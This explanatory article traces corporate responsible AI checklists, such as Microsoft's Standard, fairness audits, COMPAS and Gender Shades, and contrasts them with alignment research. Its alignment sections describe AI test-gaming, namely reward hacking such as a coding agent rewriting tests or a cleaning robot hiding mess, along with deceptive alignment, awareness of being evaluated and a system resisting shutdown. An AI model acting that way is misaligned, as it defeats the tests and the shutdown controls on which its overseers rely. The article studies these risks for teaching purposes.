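# Corporate Responsible AI Checklists: Their History and Their Relation to Alignment Research

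## Responsible AI lists and alignment research: the basic terms

Technology companies use the term "responsible AI" for their programmes for building and using artificial intelligence ethically, safely and lawfully. Since 2016 they have issued principles, internal rules, checklists, risk classifications and training courses under that name. Most of these are based on the same few values, such as fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability.

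Alignment research, by contrast, studies how to make an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. A bank has a responsible AI problem if its lending model turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. It has an alignment problem if it tells a software agent to reduce its bad debts and the agent deletes the records of them. Largely separate groups of researchers work on the two problems.

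### Fairness, from a sentence to a test

Responsible AI documents differ mainly in how much they require people to do. Microsoft's documents on fairness illustrate the range well, because the company has published or at least described one of every common type.

A principles document is a short public list of values that an organisation promises to follow in its AI work. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* web page lists six principles. The fairness principle is one sentence, "AI systems should treat all people fairly," followed by a question about how a system might allocate opportunities, resources and information. That sentence alone is too general for anyone to fail a product on it. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* that people can put the same principle into practice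 in conflicting ways, and that the conflict stays hidden while the principle is abstract.

Training courses explain the values to employees or customers, usually through examples. Microsoft's *Understand Responsible AI*, a unit on the company's public learning site, illustrates fairness with a model that helps a bank with loan applications and should predict approval or refusal without bias based on gender or ethnicity. The unit also points learners to Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, which can measure how much each feature of the data influences a prediction.

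A risk taxonomy classifies the ways AI can cause harm, so that an organisation can arrange its testing and reporting by type of harm. Microsoft's central internal taxonomy covers dozens of risks in categories that include security, privacy and psychosocial harm, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Madaio and colleagues included a much smaller taxonomy, limited to fairness, in the preamble to their *AI Fairness Checklist*. It covers systems that allocate opportunities or resources unfairly, work less well for some people than for others, reinforce stereotypes, denigrate people, or over- or underrepresent a group. Each harm needs its own kind of measurement. Error rates will show that a speech recogniser fails on certain accents, but not that an image generator draws every nurse as a woman.

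The rest of that document is a checklist, a list of questions or tasks that a team works through at set points in a project. Its items cover six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to maintenance after launch. While defining the system, the team sets fairness criteria and decides how to assess them and how much deviation to accept. It then assesses the prototype, and later the finished system, against those criteria. If the system falls short, the team revises it. If the team cannot revise it, they record why and consider abandoning development. Madaio and colleagues offered the checklist as a starting point for teams to adapt, and warned that working through the items would not guarantee fairness.

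An internal standard is a set of rules that turns principles into requirements for product teams. Microsoft (2022) publicly released the second version of its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022. It divided fairness into three goals: similar quality of service for different demographic groups, small disparities in how things like jobs, credit and housing are allocated, and as little stereotyping, demeaning or erasing of groups as possible. Teams began by filling in an impact assessment template, which Microsoft (2022) published alongside the Standard. For each fairness goal, the template has a table in which the team names the groups it is prioritizing and explains how the system might affect them.

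The team then had to choose metrics for quality of service and record, for each one, any minimum score that every group should reach and the largest acceptable difference between groups. In an invented example, the team behind a speech-to-text product requires 90% of words correct for every group and a gap of no more than 3 percentage points. In testing, the product gets 96% of words right for one group and 91% for another. Both groups clear the minimum, but the gap is 5 points, so the product misses its target. The team must now reconsider its training data, features, objective function and training algorithm, and document any factor that justifies the remaining difference, such as background noise.

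Unlike the sentence on the web page, this is a test that a product can fail. It is looser than it first appears, though, because Microsoft let the team choose both numbers and evidently expected some products to ship with a gap above the target, since one requirement was to tell customers about such gaps. Microsoft required no numerical target for stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs. Teams instead had to plan and carry out an evaluation, reconsider the system's design to minimise the risk, and publish information about the risk for customers. Microsoft acknowledged that methods for reducing these harms were less advanced. The company has since restructured the Standard.

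### Alignment and reward hacking

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind alignment, which predates the term, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire."

Developers of modern AI often specify a system's purpose indirectly. In reinforcement learning, they write a reward function, a rule that awards points for results, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to collect more points. Developers of chat models often derive the reward from people's judgements of which answers are better. The reward is a proxy for the purpose and may represent it poorly.

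Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on its training measure without doing what the developers wanted. If programmers reward a coding agent for every test that its program passes, the agent may learn to rewrite the tests so that a program that does not work still passes. The fault here is in the reward, and in principle the developers could fix it by writing a better one.

### CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong goal

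In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training signal was correct. The standard demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must pass obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Software generates many different levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising moves.

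In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. They then tested the agents with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents navigated the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The reward worked as the designers intended, giving 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. It stayed the same in the test, where the agents' low scores correctly reflected their failure. If the agents had been reward hacking, they would have scored high despite failing.

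The agents had not lost their skill. An agent without it would have died on an obstacle or got stuck, and Langosco and colleagues counted such cases separately, as failures of capability. The intended objective, R, was to get the coin, while the objective that fits the agents' behaviour, R′, was to go right. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so any run that achieved one objective achieved the other, and training reinforced both equally. R′ was apparently easier to learn. More practice on the same levels could not have corrected the agents, because going right always led to the coin there.

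When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of the failure and a similar fix. Agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere.

Counting coins is a poor way to detect the problem, though. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent still picked up the coin in 59% of the levels with random placement, but mostly by running into it on its way past. A baseline agent picked it up in 55.5%.

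The agents might have learned to go right, or they might have learned to head for the wall behind the coin's usual place. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. Agents that reached the wall carried on through it all 114 times. But the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest value to the position just before the wall. So the critic and the part of the system that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

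Speaking of a small game-playing network's "goal" is shorthand for a pattern in its behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to make the shorthand exact. Take the path τ that a system follows in the new environment. Let A(τ) be the probability of that path averaged over agents that each pursue some reward function, and D(τ) its probability averaged over "devices", their word for policies that do not optimise for anything. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the system earns little reward while, on average over its paths,

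A(τ) > D(τ).

The behaviour looks purposeful, but the purpose is wrong. In a test on a grid small enough for the calculation, a policy that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent under the definition, while one that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation is intractable for large environments, so the definition is more useful for clarifying the idea than as a practical test.

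### Deceptive alignment

A CoinRun agent conceals nothing, so anyone who moves the coin can see its error. Deceptive alignment is harder to detect because the system has other goals but behaves well during training or testing, expecting to gain by it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes the usual scenario, in which the system hides long-term or broad objectives until it can pursue them without human interference.

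This demands much more of a system than running to the right does, because the system has to distinguish training or testing from ordinary use and plan accordingly. If it can, then varying the test, which worked so well for CoinRun, becomes much less effective, because the system may behave well on every variation that it recognises as a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by researchers and officials from 13 countries, counts behaviour that undermines human control, including models' awareness of being under evaluation, as a major challenge to safety testing.

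### What a system does and what it is trying to do

Microsoft's fairness test compares results for different groups of people, regardless of how those results were produced. The CoinRun experiment distinguishes between two explanations for results that had looked identical. More generally, most items on responsible AI lists concern what a system does to people, while alignment concerns what the system is trying to do. A hiring agent that faithfully carries out a prejudiced employer's wishes is aligned with its user but unfair to applicants, and a misaligned coding agent that rewrites its tests may still treat every demographic group alike.

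The two concerns can conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues observe that many social harms come from incompetence, as when a predictive policing model learns shallow or biased associations from its data, whereas people who fear AI escaping human control have a very competent system in mind. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome a model that makes fewer things up, but someone worried about hidden goals may object because the improvement also makes the model more capable, unless it comes with specific countermeasures.

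Responsible AI lists and alignment research also overlap, in places closely. Under its reliability goals, Microsoft had teams identify the "operational factors" on which safe performance depends, and check that the training and test data covered a suitable range of settings for each. If CoinRun had been a Microsoft product and its team had listed the coin's position as such a factor, these rules would have led them directly to the remedy that worked. But someone would have had to think of the coin's position beforehand.

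Responsible AI lists and alignment research also share a concern with human oversight. Microsoft's 2022 Standard required that the people in charge of a system understand when and how to override or interrupt it, and that teams evaluate whether those people can do so, in realistic conditions where possible. Alignment researchers want people to have that ability as well, but Langosco and colleagues raise the possibility that a highly advanced system with the wrong goal might prevent its operators from shutting it down. Microsoft's requirements did not address systems that resist human control.

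Some authors use both terms more broadly. Jha and colleagues find three meanings of "AI alignment" in the machine learning literature: reliably doing the tasks that people set, avoiding harm to society (including bias and inequality), and not pursuing undesirable ends, with an AI takeover as the central fear. The phrase first appeared around 2016 among researchers with that last concern. A company that calls its model "aligned" may mean only the first, that the model follows instructions. Under the second meaning, a fairness audit is alignment work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, apply "responsible AI" to all technical and social efforts to make AI safe, ethical and beneficial, which includes research on deceptive alignment.

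## The Asilomar Principles and the Partnership on AI, 2015 to 2017

In the first widely signed documents on the risks of AI, researchers and company leaders listed privacy, inequality and unemployment alongside the alignment of AI systems with human values. Research on fairness in machine learning was growing at the same time, at separate meetings. Companies later found its results easier to turn into product requirements.

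### The Puerto Rico letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It invited AI researchers from universities and companies, and experts in economics, law and ethics. The organisers kept the press out and asked participants not to repeat one another's remarks without permission, according to *AI conference* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) reported that the institute shared the cost with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

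An open letter followed, in which the signatories called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reported over 70 signatories on 11 January, and the total eventually passed 11,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists among the prominent signatories the three co-founders of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Guruduth Banavar of IBM. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, also signed.

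A research agenda accompanied the letter. Its published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term priorities included unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons, liability for self-driving cars and software reliability. The discussion of them mentioned race and gender once, in a warning that automation might widen income gaps along those lines, and did not mention discriminatory algorithms. The long-term priorities were largely what people now call alignment: how to give a powerful system human values, how to stop it from manipulating its own reward signal, and how to build "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction or shutdown.

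Russell and colleagues also explained why engineers could not simply prove a system safe. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is a bad requirement. In their example of a bad ψ, a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible keeps emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. A proof could not have revealed this mistake, because "beneficial" has no formal definition against which to check a requirement.

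### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

The next year, six researchers tied the long-term worries to the machine learning of the time. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Three of the six worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and one at OpenAI. The other two, at Stanford and Berkeley, had signed the Puerto Rico letter as graduate students. The six saw no need to discuss superintelligent machines and thought that doing so could make the debate speculative and imprecise. They illustrated their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

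Two of the problems arise when designers write the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it, which is a *negative side effect*. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision or cover the mess up, which is *reward hacking*.

*Scalable oversight* is the problem that arises when an objective takes too much effort to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it cannot ask everyone in the office about every object.

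In the remaining two cases, the objective is correct but the learning goes wrong. *Safe exploration* means trying new ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Distributional shift* is a change between training and use, as when a robot trained in factories uses harsh factory cleaning fluids in an office. The CoinRun agents' failure is an example of distributional shift.

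Amodei and colleagues' treatment of side effects shows how far the field was from having rules for engineers. Designers can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but they cannot list everything in a building that it might damage. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising change in general, using *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the present state of the world and its state at the start. A robot with this penalty would try to prevent all change, including changes that people make. It might be better to compare the present state with the one that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. But suddenly doing nothing is also unsafe if the robot is carrying a heavy box. They considered several more ideas, found faults in most, and offered the rest as research directions.

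Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on fairness and privacy, but treated accidents as another class of problem. They listed fairness, privacy, security and transparency as related topics and predicted a fruitful intersection with work on accidents. One of their proposed experiments already overlapped with fairness work. They suggested training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and checking whether its confidence estimates were reliable for noisy or accented speech. A team testing for fairness would use much the same recordings, but mainly to check whether speakers with some accents get worse results than others.

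### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced a joint nonprofit, the Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) was the announcement from DeepMind, which Google owned. Apple joined in early 2017. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had outlined some principles for AI in the summer of 2016, but the partnership was the large companies' first joint effort of this kind.

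The Partnership had a direct link to the Puerto Rico conference. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) lists Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Horvitz as its chairs, and Yann LeCun and IBM's Francesca Rossi among its other leaders. All four had signed the open letter, and Rossi was also a scientific adviser to the Future of Life Institute.

The founding press release, quoted in *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI* (Hager, 2016), promised research on fairness and inclusivity as well as on reliability and robustness. The eight commitments in the Partnership on AI's *Tenets* are vaguer and do not contain the words "fair" or "aligned". Several are about consulting the public and sharing research. Members also promised to protect privacy and security, to oppose uses of AI that would violate human rights, to make the technology robust and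 keep it "within secure constraints", and to make its operation understandable.

Both ideas appear in the Partnership's working areas, or "thematic pillars". Data & Society (2017), a research institute that joined in May 2017, listed seven. The Partnership on AI's *About Us* page describes the two most relevant here. Under "Safety-Critical AI", which is mainly about fields such as healthcare and transport, the members wanted systems that are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with the ethics and preferences of people" they affect. Under "Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI", they wanted methods to detect and correct biases hidden in data, and systems that can explain their inferences. A third pillar, on collaboration between people and AI, also included some alignment research, on systems that work with people to resolve uncertainty about human goals. The other pillars dealt with labour and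 the economy, influences on society, AI for social good, and special initiatives.

The Partnership on AI's membership was just as mixed. OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union were already partners when the Partnership announced 22 new members in May 2017. These included Human Rights Watch, Data & Society and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which said it would concentrate on the Partnership's safety pillar.

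### The 23 Asilomar Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, this time to produce a list of principles. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the method. Before the meeting, the organisers collected opinions from existing reports on how to manage AI, merged those that overlapped into a draft list, and revised it heavily in response to participants' suggestions in a survey. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles and wrote new ones, sometimes leaving several versions of the same principle. All the participants then gave their opinion of every version, and the organisers kept only those with at least 90% support.

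Gizmodo reported that discussion was often contentious, and 90% is a demanding threshold. But it measures agreement only among people one institute had invited, and the wording of some principles suggests that they were phrased cautiously to reach it. "Capability Caution", for example, states that there is no consensus and calls only for avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.

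The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are divided into three groups. Five principles on research issues cover funding, cooperation and avoiding races that lead teams to cut corners on safety. Thirteen on ethics and values include privacy, shared prosperity and an explanation of any harm that a system causes. This group also includes value alignment for "highly autonomous" systems and human control, meaning that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. The last five, on longer-term issues, include planning against catastrophic and existential risks and strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves.

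None of the 23 Asilomar principles mentions bias or discrimination. One could read a ban on discrimination into the principle that AI should be compatible with human dignity and rights. Another principle requires autonomous systems involved in judicial decisions to give explanations that a competent human authority can audit, but a court could have a full explanation of a score that treats two groups unequally.

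One count on the institute's website lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people as signers. A separate counter there shows 5,720. Signers wanted different things from the list. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, chose value alignment as a central problem, because robots will "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do." Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with "Capability Caution" but worried that it hinted that superhuman AI was imminent, and so distracted from nearer problems such as job losses. Critics of alignment research later made the same complaint.

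As late as 2023, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a measure for the state legislature to endorse all 23 Asilomar principles.

### Fairness research and the COMPAS dispute

Fairness researchers had begun meeting shortly before the Puerto Rico conference. On 12 December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop in Montreal on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, known as FAT/ML, at what was then the NIPS conference. In the blog post *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), mathbabe, who took part, welcomed the mix of people from law, computer science and policy, having known of nobody else working on these questions in 2011.

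In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas presented the workshop as a response to a 2014 White House report, which warned that decisions based on big data could discriminate even when nobody intended it. They asked researchers which formal properties would make a classifier fair, and whether there were ways to test existing classifiers for compliance with a policy. Their questions are still on the website of the conference, which is now called NeurIPS.

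In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, ran a test of this kind on a commercial product. COMPAS, made by a company called Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, officials used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with later arrests. They counted scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and anything above as higher risk, and got these results for black and white defendants:

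| | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest within two years | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest within two years | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

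Northpointe replied that COMPAS was unbiased because its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Anthony Flores, Christopher Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to the Crime and Justice Institute, where Bechtel worked. ProPublica acknowledged in its response to Northpointe that the overall accuracy was similar, but argued that things look very different to a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal.

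Both sides had their sums right. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of its higher-risk scores that prove correct, and FNR and FPR its false negative and false positive rates. Then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In ProPublica's table, *p* is 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the white defendants had had the same PPV and FNR as the black defendants, their false positive rate would still have been about 27%, compared with 45% for the black defendants. As long as *p* differs between groups and the predictions are imperfect, a score with some ability to pick out reoffenders cannot be equal across groups on all three measures, so somebody has to decide which measure matters most.

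The value of *p* may itself be unreliable. ProPublica counted arrests, which depend on the police as well as the defendant, and cited researchers who suspected that bias in the justice system distorts such figures. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also identified a data-processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affected PPV but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

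### Why fairness was easier to put into requirements

A company could copy ProPublica's method without looking inside the model. It needed to know each person's score, what happened afterwards and which group the person belonged to. Nothing in the safety literature of the time was as ready for use. Russell and colleagues had concluded that nobody could verify that a specification was beneficial, and Amodei and colleagues had proposed experiments. According to the Partnership on AI, a toolkit for engineers was still only a potential project when its working group on safety-critical AI first met in May 2018.

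Companies were also paying attention to fairness research. Hanna Wallach, a Microsoft researcher, spoke at the first FAT/ML workshop, and Microsoft publicised her talk in *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. The Partnership's board invited Julia Angwin, one of the ProPublica journalists behind the COMPAS story, to its 2017 retreat.

The claim that companies favoured fairness *because* they could test for it is an inference, but Microsoft's 2022 Standard gives it some support. The Standard included fairness targets and covered a version of distributional shift, probably the easiest of the five accident problems to test for, but it did not cover systems that resist human control.

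Outside pressure may explain as much. The White House had asked for technical expertise to stop discrimination, and by 2018 the organisers of FAT/ML had written that policymakers, regulators and advocates were worried about it. The products of the time probably mattered as well. Amodei and colleagues expected accidents to become more important as AI systems grew more autonomous, and thought that systems which only make recommendations had relatively limited potential for harm. Most of what companies sold in 2016 was closer to a recommender than to a cleaning robot. COMPAS also only made recommendations, and the five accident problems did not directly cover the kind of harm that ProPublica found in it.

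Companies also had no ready-made test to adopt as a requirement. COMPAS, the recidivism risk tool, comes close to passing a test of equal positive predictive value across racial groups but clearly fails one of equal false positive rates, so a product team would have to choose between the two measures before it could set a target.

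## Microsoft's six principles and its Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft took about six years to turn its chief executive's list of values into published rules with targets that a product could fail to meet. It has published or described most of the steps, so outsiders can see which items it added and dropped, but seldom why.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Within a day it was posting offensive messages. By that Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised (Vanian 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one (quoted in Durusau 2016, *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?*).

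Satya Nadella, the chief executive, gave his own account that September in an interview for Quartz's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella on artificial intelligence, algorithmic accountability*. He compared the episode to attacks that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, except that these attackers had polluted the text Tay learned from. He also said that Microsoft had not had the same trouble in China, where online conversation is different. Tay's failure was therefore partly a case of distributional shift, the gap between training and use that Amodei and colleagues described the same year. People who wanted the system to fail made it much worse, and nothing suggests that Tay had a hidden aim.

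Nadella told Quartz that Tay had helped ground the company in its design principles, especially accountability, and had raised practical questions about quality assurance. One was whether to test such a system on a different body of text first. He had been talking about principles for months by then, so Tay was probably one of several influences on them.

### From Nadella's essay to the six principles

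Nadella set out his principles in the online magazine Slate on 28 June 2016, under the title "The Partnership of the Future". Cosmic Log's *Microsoft's CEO lays out his 10 laws of AI* (2016) counted six "musts" for AI and four for the people living with it. An article carried by MacSurfer mentioned both Nadella's list and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had come out a week before Nadella's piece. Its writer compared the list with Isaac Asimov's science-fiction laws for robots. Nadella's rules had more to do with the social impact of AI than with stopping robots from attacking people, and the writer thought they might sound duller than Asimov's but were much more important.

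The essay appeared in a week when the physicist Stephen Hawking had again warned about AI. Nadella thought it more productive to debate the values of the people and institutions building AI than to debate good versus evil, according to Dice's *Microsoft CEO* (2016). He made the same argument at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, according to Computing's *Satya Nadella*. He recalled that Hawking had asked what would happen if AI became more intelligent than people and they could not control it. Nadella answered that it was "up to us" and that developers needed a set of design principles. Alignment researchers would agree about the need for design, but they worry that developers with good values may still produce a system that does not share them.

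Microsoft published its current six principles in January 2018 in the book *The Future Computed*. The table compares them with the essay. MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence* preserves most of the essay's wording.

| Nadella's essay, 2016 | Principle, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Guard against bias | Fairness | Renamed and broadened |
| No separate item | Reliability and safety | Added |
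| Intelligent privacy | Privacy and security | Security added |
| Efficiency without destroying people's dignity | Inclusiveness | Diversity kept, efficiency and dignity dropped |
| Transparency | Transparency | Kept |
| Algorithmic accountability | Accountability | Name largely kept, meaning changed |
| Assist humanity | None | Dropped |

Nadella had already raised some of these additions elsewhere in his essay. In a passage that Leonhard (2016) quotes, he asked for protections for security as well as privacy, and for technology that is "inclusive and respectful to everyone."

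The change to accountability matters most for alignment. In 2016, accountability meant that people should be able to undo unintended harm, and that designers should prepare for the unexpected as well as the expected. This described a property of the technology, similar to what alignment researchers call corrigibility. The later wording, in Microsoft's *Understand considerations for responsible AI*, is "People should be accountable for AI systems," which describes who must answer for a system, whether or not anyone can reverse what it does. Microsoft also dropped "assist humanity" and its explicit call to respect human autonomy as machines become more autonomous.

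Microsoft has given little explanation for the change. Its 2020 summary, *Our approach to responsible AI*, says only that the 2016 principles "evolved into the six." One plausible reason is that a company can assign fairness or security to a product team, but no single team can ensure that AI assists humanity.

### The Aether Committee and sensitive uses

Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded the Aether Committee in 2016 to advise senior leaders on AI. Horvitz, who had signed the Puerto Rico letter and co-chaired the Partnership on AI, chaired the committee. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on his website, it helped develop and refine the principles.

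Experts from across the company sat on its working groups. The groups Microsoft named in 2020 covered sensitive uses, bias and fairness, intelligibility and explanation, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering practice. No group was dedicated to alignment, although Horvitz knew the subject well. The working groups also produced software, including Fairlearn, which measures and reduces differences in a model's performance between groups of people.

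The sensitive uses group had the most direct effect on products. In 2017 it proposed three criteria for sending a project to a special review before release. A use is sensitive if the use or misuse of the system has a significant probability of

- causing significant physical or psychological injury to an individual;
- having a consequential negative effect on someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, education, employment, healthcare or housing;
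- restricting or undermining someone's human rights, including privacy, freedom of expression and freedom from discrimination.

Software that ranks job applicants meets the second criterion even if it works perfectly, because an employer could misuse it. Reviewers studied each case in light of earlier decisions and wrote guidance for the product team. They took hard cases to the full committee and sometimes presented several options to the company's senior leadership. As a result, Microsoft declined some customers' projects and placed limits on others, though Horvitz's page does not give numbers.

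All three criteria concern what happens to people. If developers could not tell what goal a system had learned, the system would have counted as sensitive only if they also foresaw an injury, a lost opportunity or a violated right.

In 2019 Microsoft set up the Office of Responsible AI, now led by Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel. The Office took over the reviews and became responsible for internal rules, helping staff and customers adopt them, and public policy. It also wrote the Responsible AI Standard with Aether's experts; the first version dates from the same year. Aether went back to giving advice. It has run long studies of systems including GPT-4 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, in which experts looked for "potentially costly behaviors" months before public release.

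### Gender Shades

In February 2018, weeks after Microsoft had promised that its systems would treat everyone fairly, two researchers showed that one of them did not. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. For *Gender Shades* they collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type. They then ran the pictures through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. These were the error rates:

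| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error rate, but it still misclassified a fifth of the darker-skinned women. Its error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for everyone with darker skin, so checking by gender or skin type alone would have understated how badly it served darker-skinned women.

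Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded its training data and improved the classifier, reducing errors by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and nine times for women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found an error rate of 1.5% for darker-skinned women. The improvement was large, but they used the same photographs, so the result is weaker evidence of the classifier's accuracy on other faces.

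Nadella had told Quartz something similar about bias in image recognition. Microsoft would be accountable for bias as it was for bugs, and would retrain the system when somebody found a fault. He had also said he did not want to think of the matter as keeping a scorecard. But waiting for outsiders to find faults has an obvious weakness, and the next version of the Standard resembled a scorecard.

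### The 2022 Standard

A core group of more than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists wrote the second version, according to Microsoft's reference guide to it. Microsoft (2022) explained its structure in a blog post. Each principle breaks down into goals, each goal into requirements, and some requirements come with recommended tools and practices. In the public text there are 17 goals and 87 numbered requirements:

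| Principle | Goals | Requirements | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Impact assessment; oversight of significant adverse impacts; fitness for purpose; data governance; human oversight and control | 26 | 2 |
| Transparency | Intelligibility for decision making; communication to stakeholders; disclosure of AI interaction | 14 | 3 |
| Fairness | Quality of service; allocation of resources and opportunities; less stereotyping, demeaning and erasing | 25 | 29 |
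| Reliability and safety | Guidance on safe operation; failures and remediation; ongoing monitoring | 22 | 4 |
| Privacy and security | Compliance with the company's privacy standard and its security policy | 0 | 0 |
| Inclusiveness | Compliance with the company's accessibility standards | 0 | 0 |

The Standard treated the six principles very unequally. For privacy, security and inclusiveness, it only referred teams to Microsoft's existing rules. In Nadella's essay, inclusiveness had involved cultural diversity and wide participation in design. The Standard narrowed it to accessibility, although its fairness goals covered marginalised groups.

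Fairness accounted for 29 of the 38 recommendations. Several pointed to Fairlearn or to InterpretML, another product of Aether's working groups. Microsoft removed some internal references before publication, so its staff may have had a fuller list. Even so, the count suggests that Microsoft had much more to offer engineers measuring a disparity than engineers checking whether an operator could stop a system.

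The fairness rules required teams to consider groups "defined by a combination of factors" as well as by a single factor. This requirement seems to reflect the lesson of *Gender Shades*, but that is an inference, since Microsoft did not name the study there.

By then Microsoft was also withdrawing the kind of product that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. IAPP's *Microsoft unveils framework for responsible AI* reported that the company was ending the use of tools that infer emotion, gender or age from faces. Microsoft also restricted access to some facial recognition features. A fairness target alone would not have required this decision, because the accuracy gap between groups had almost closed in the 2019 retest.

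### Human oversight, from requirement to sign-off

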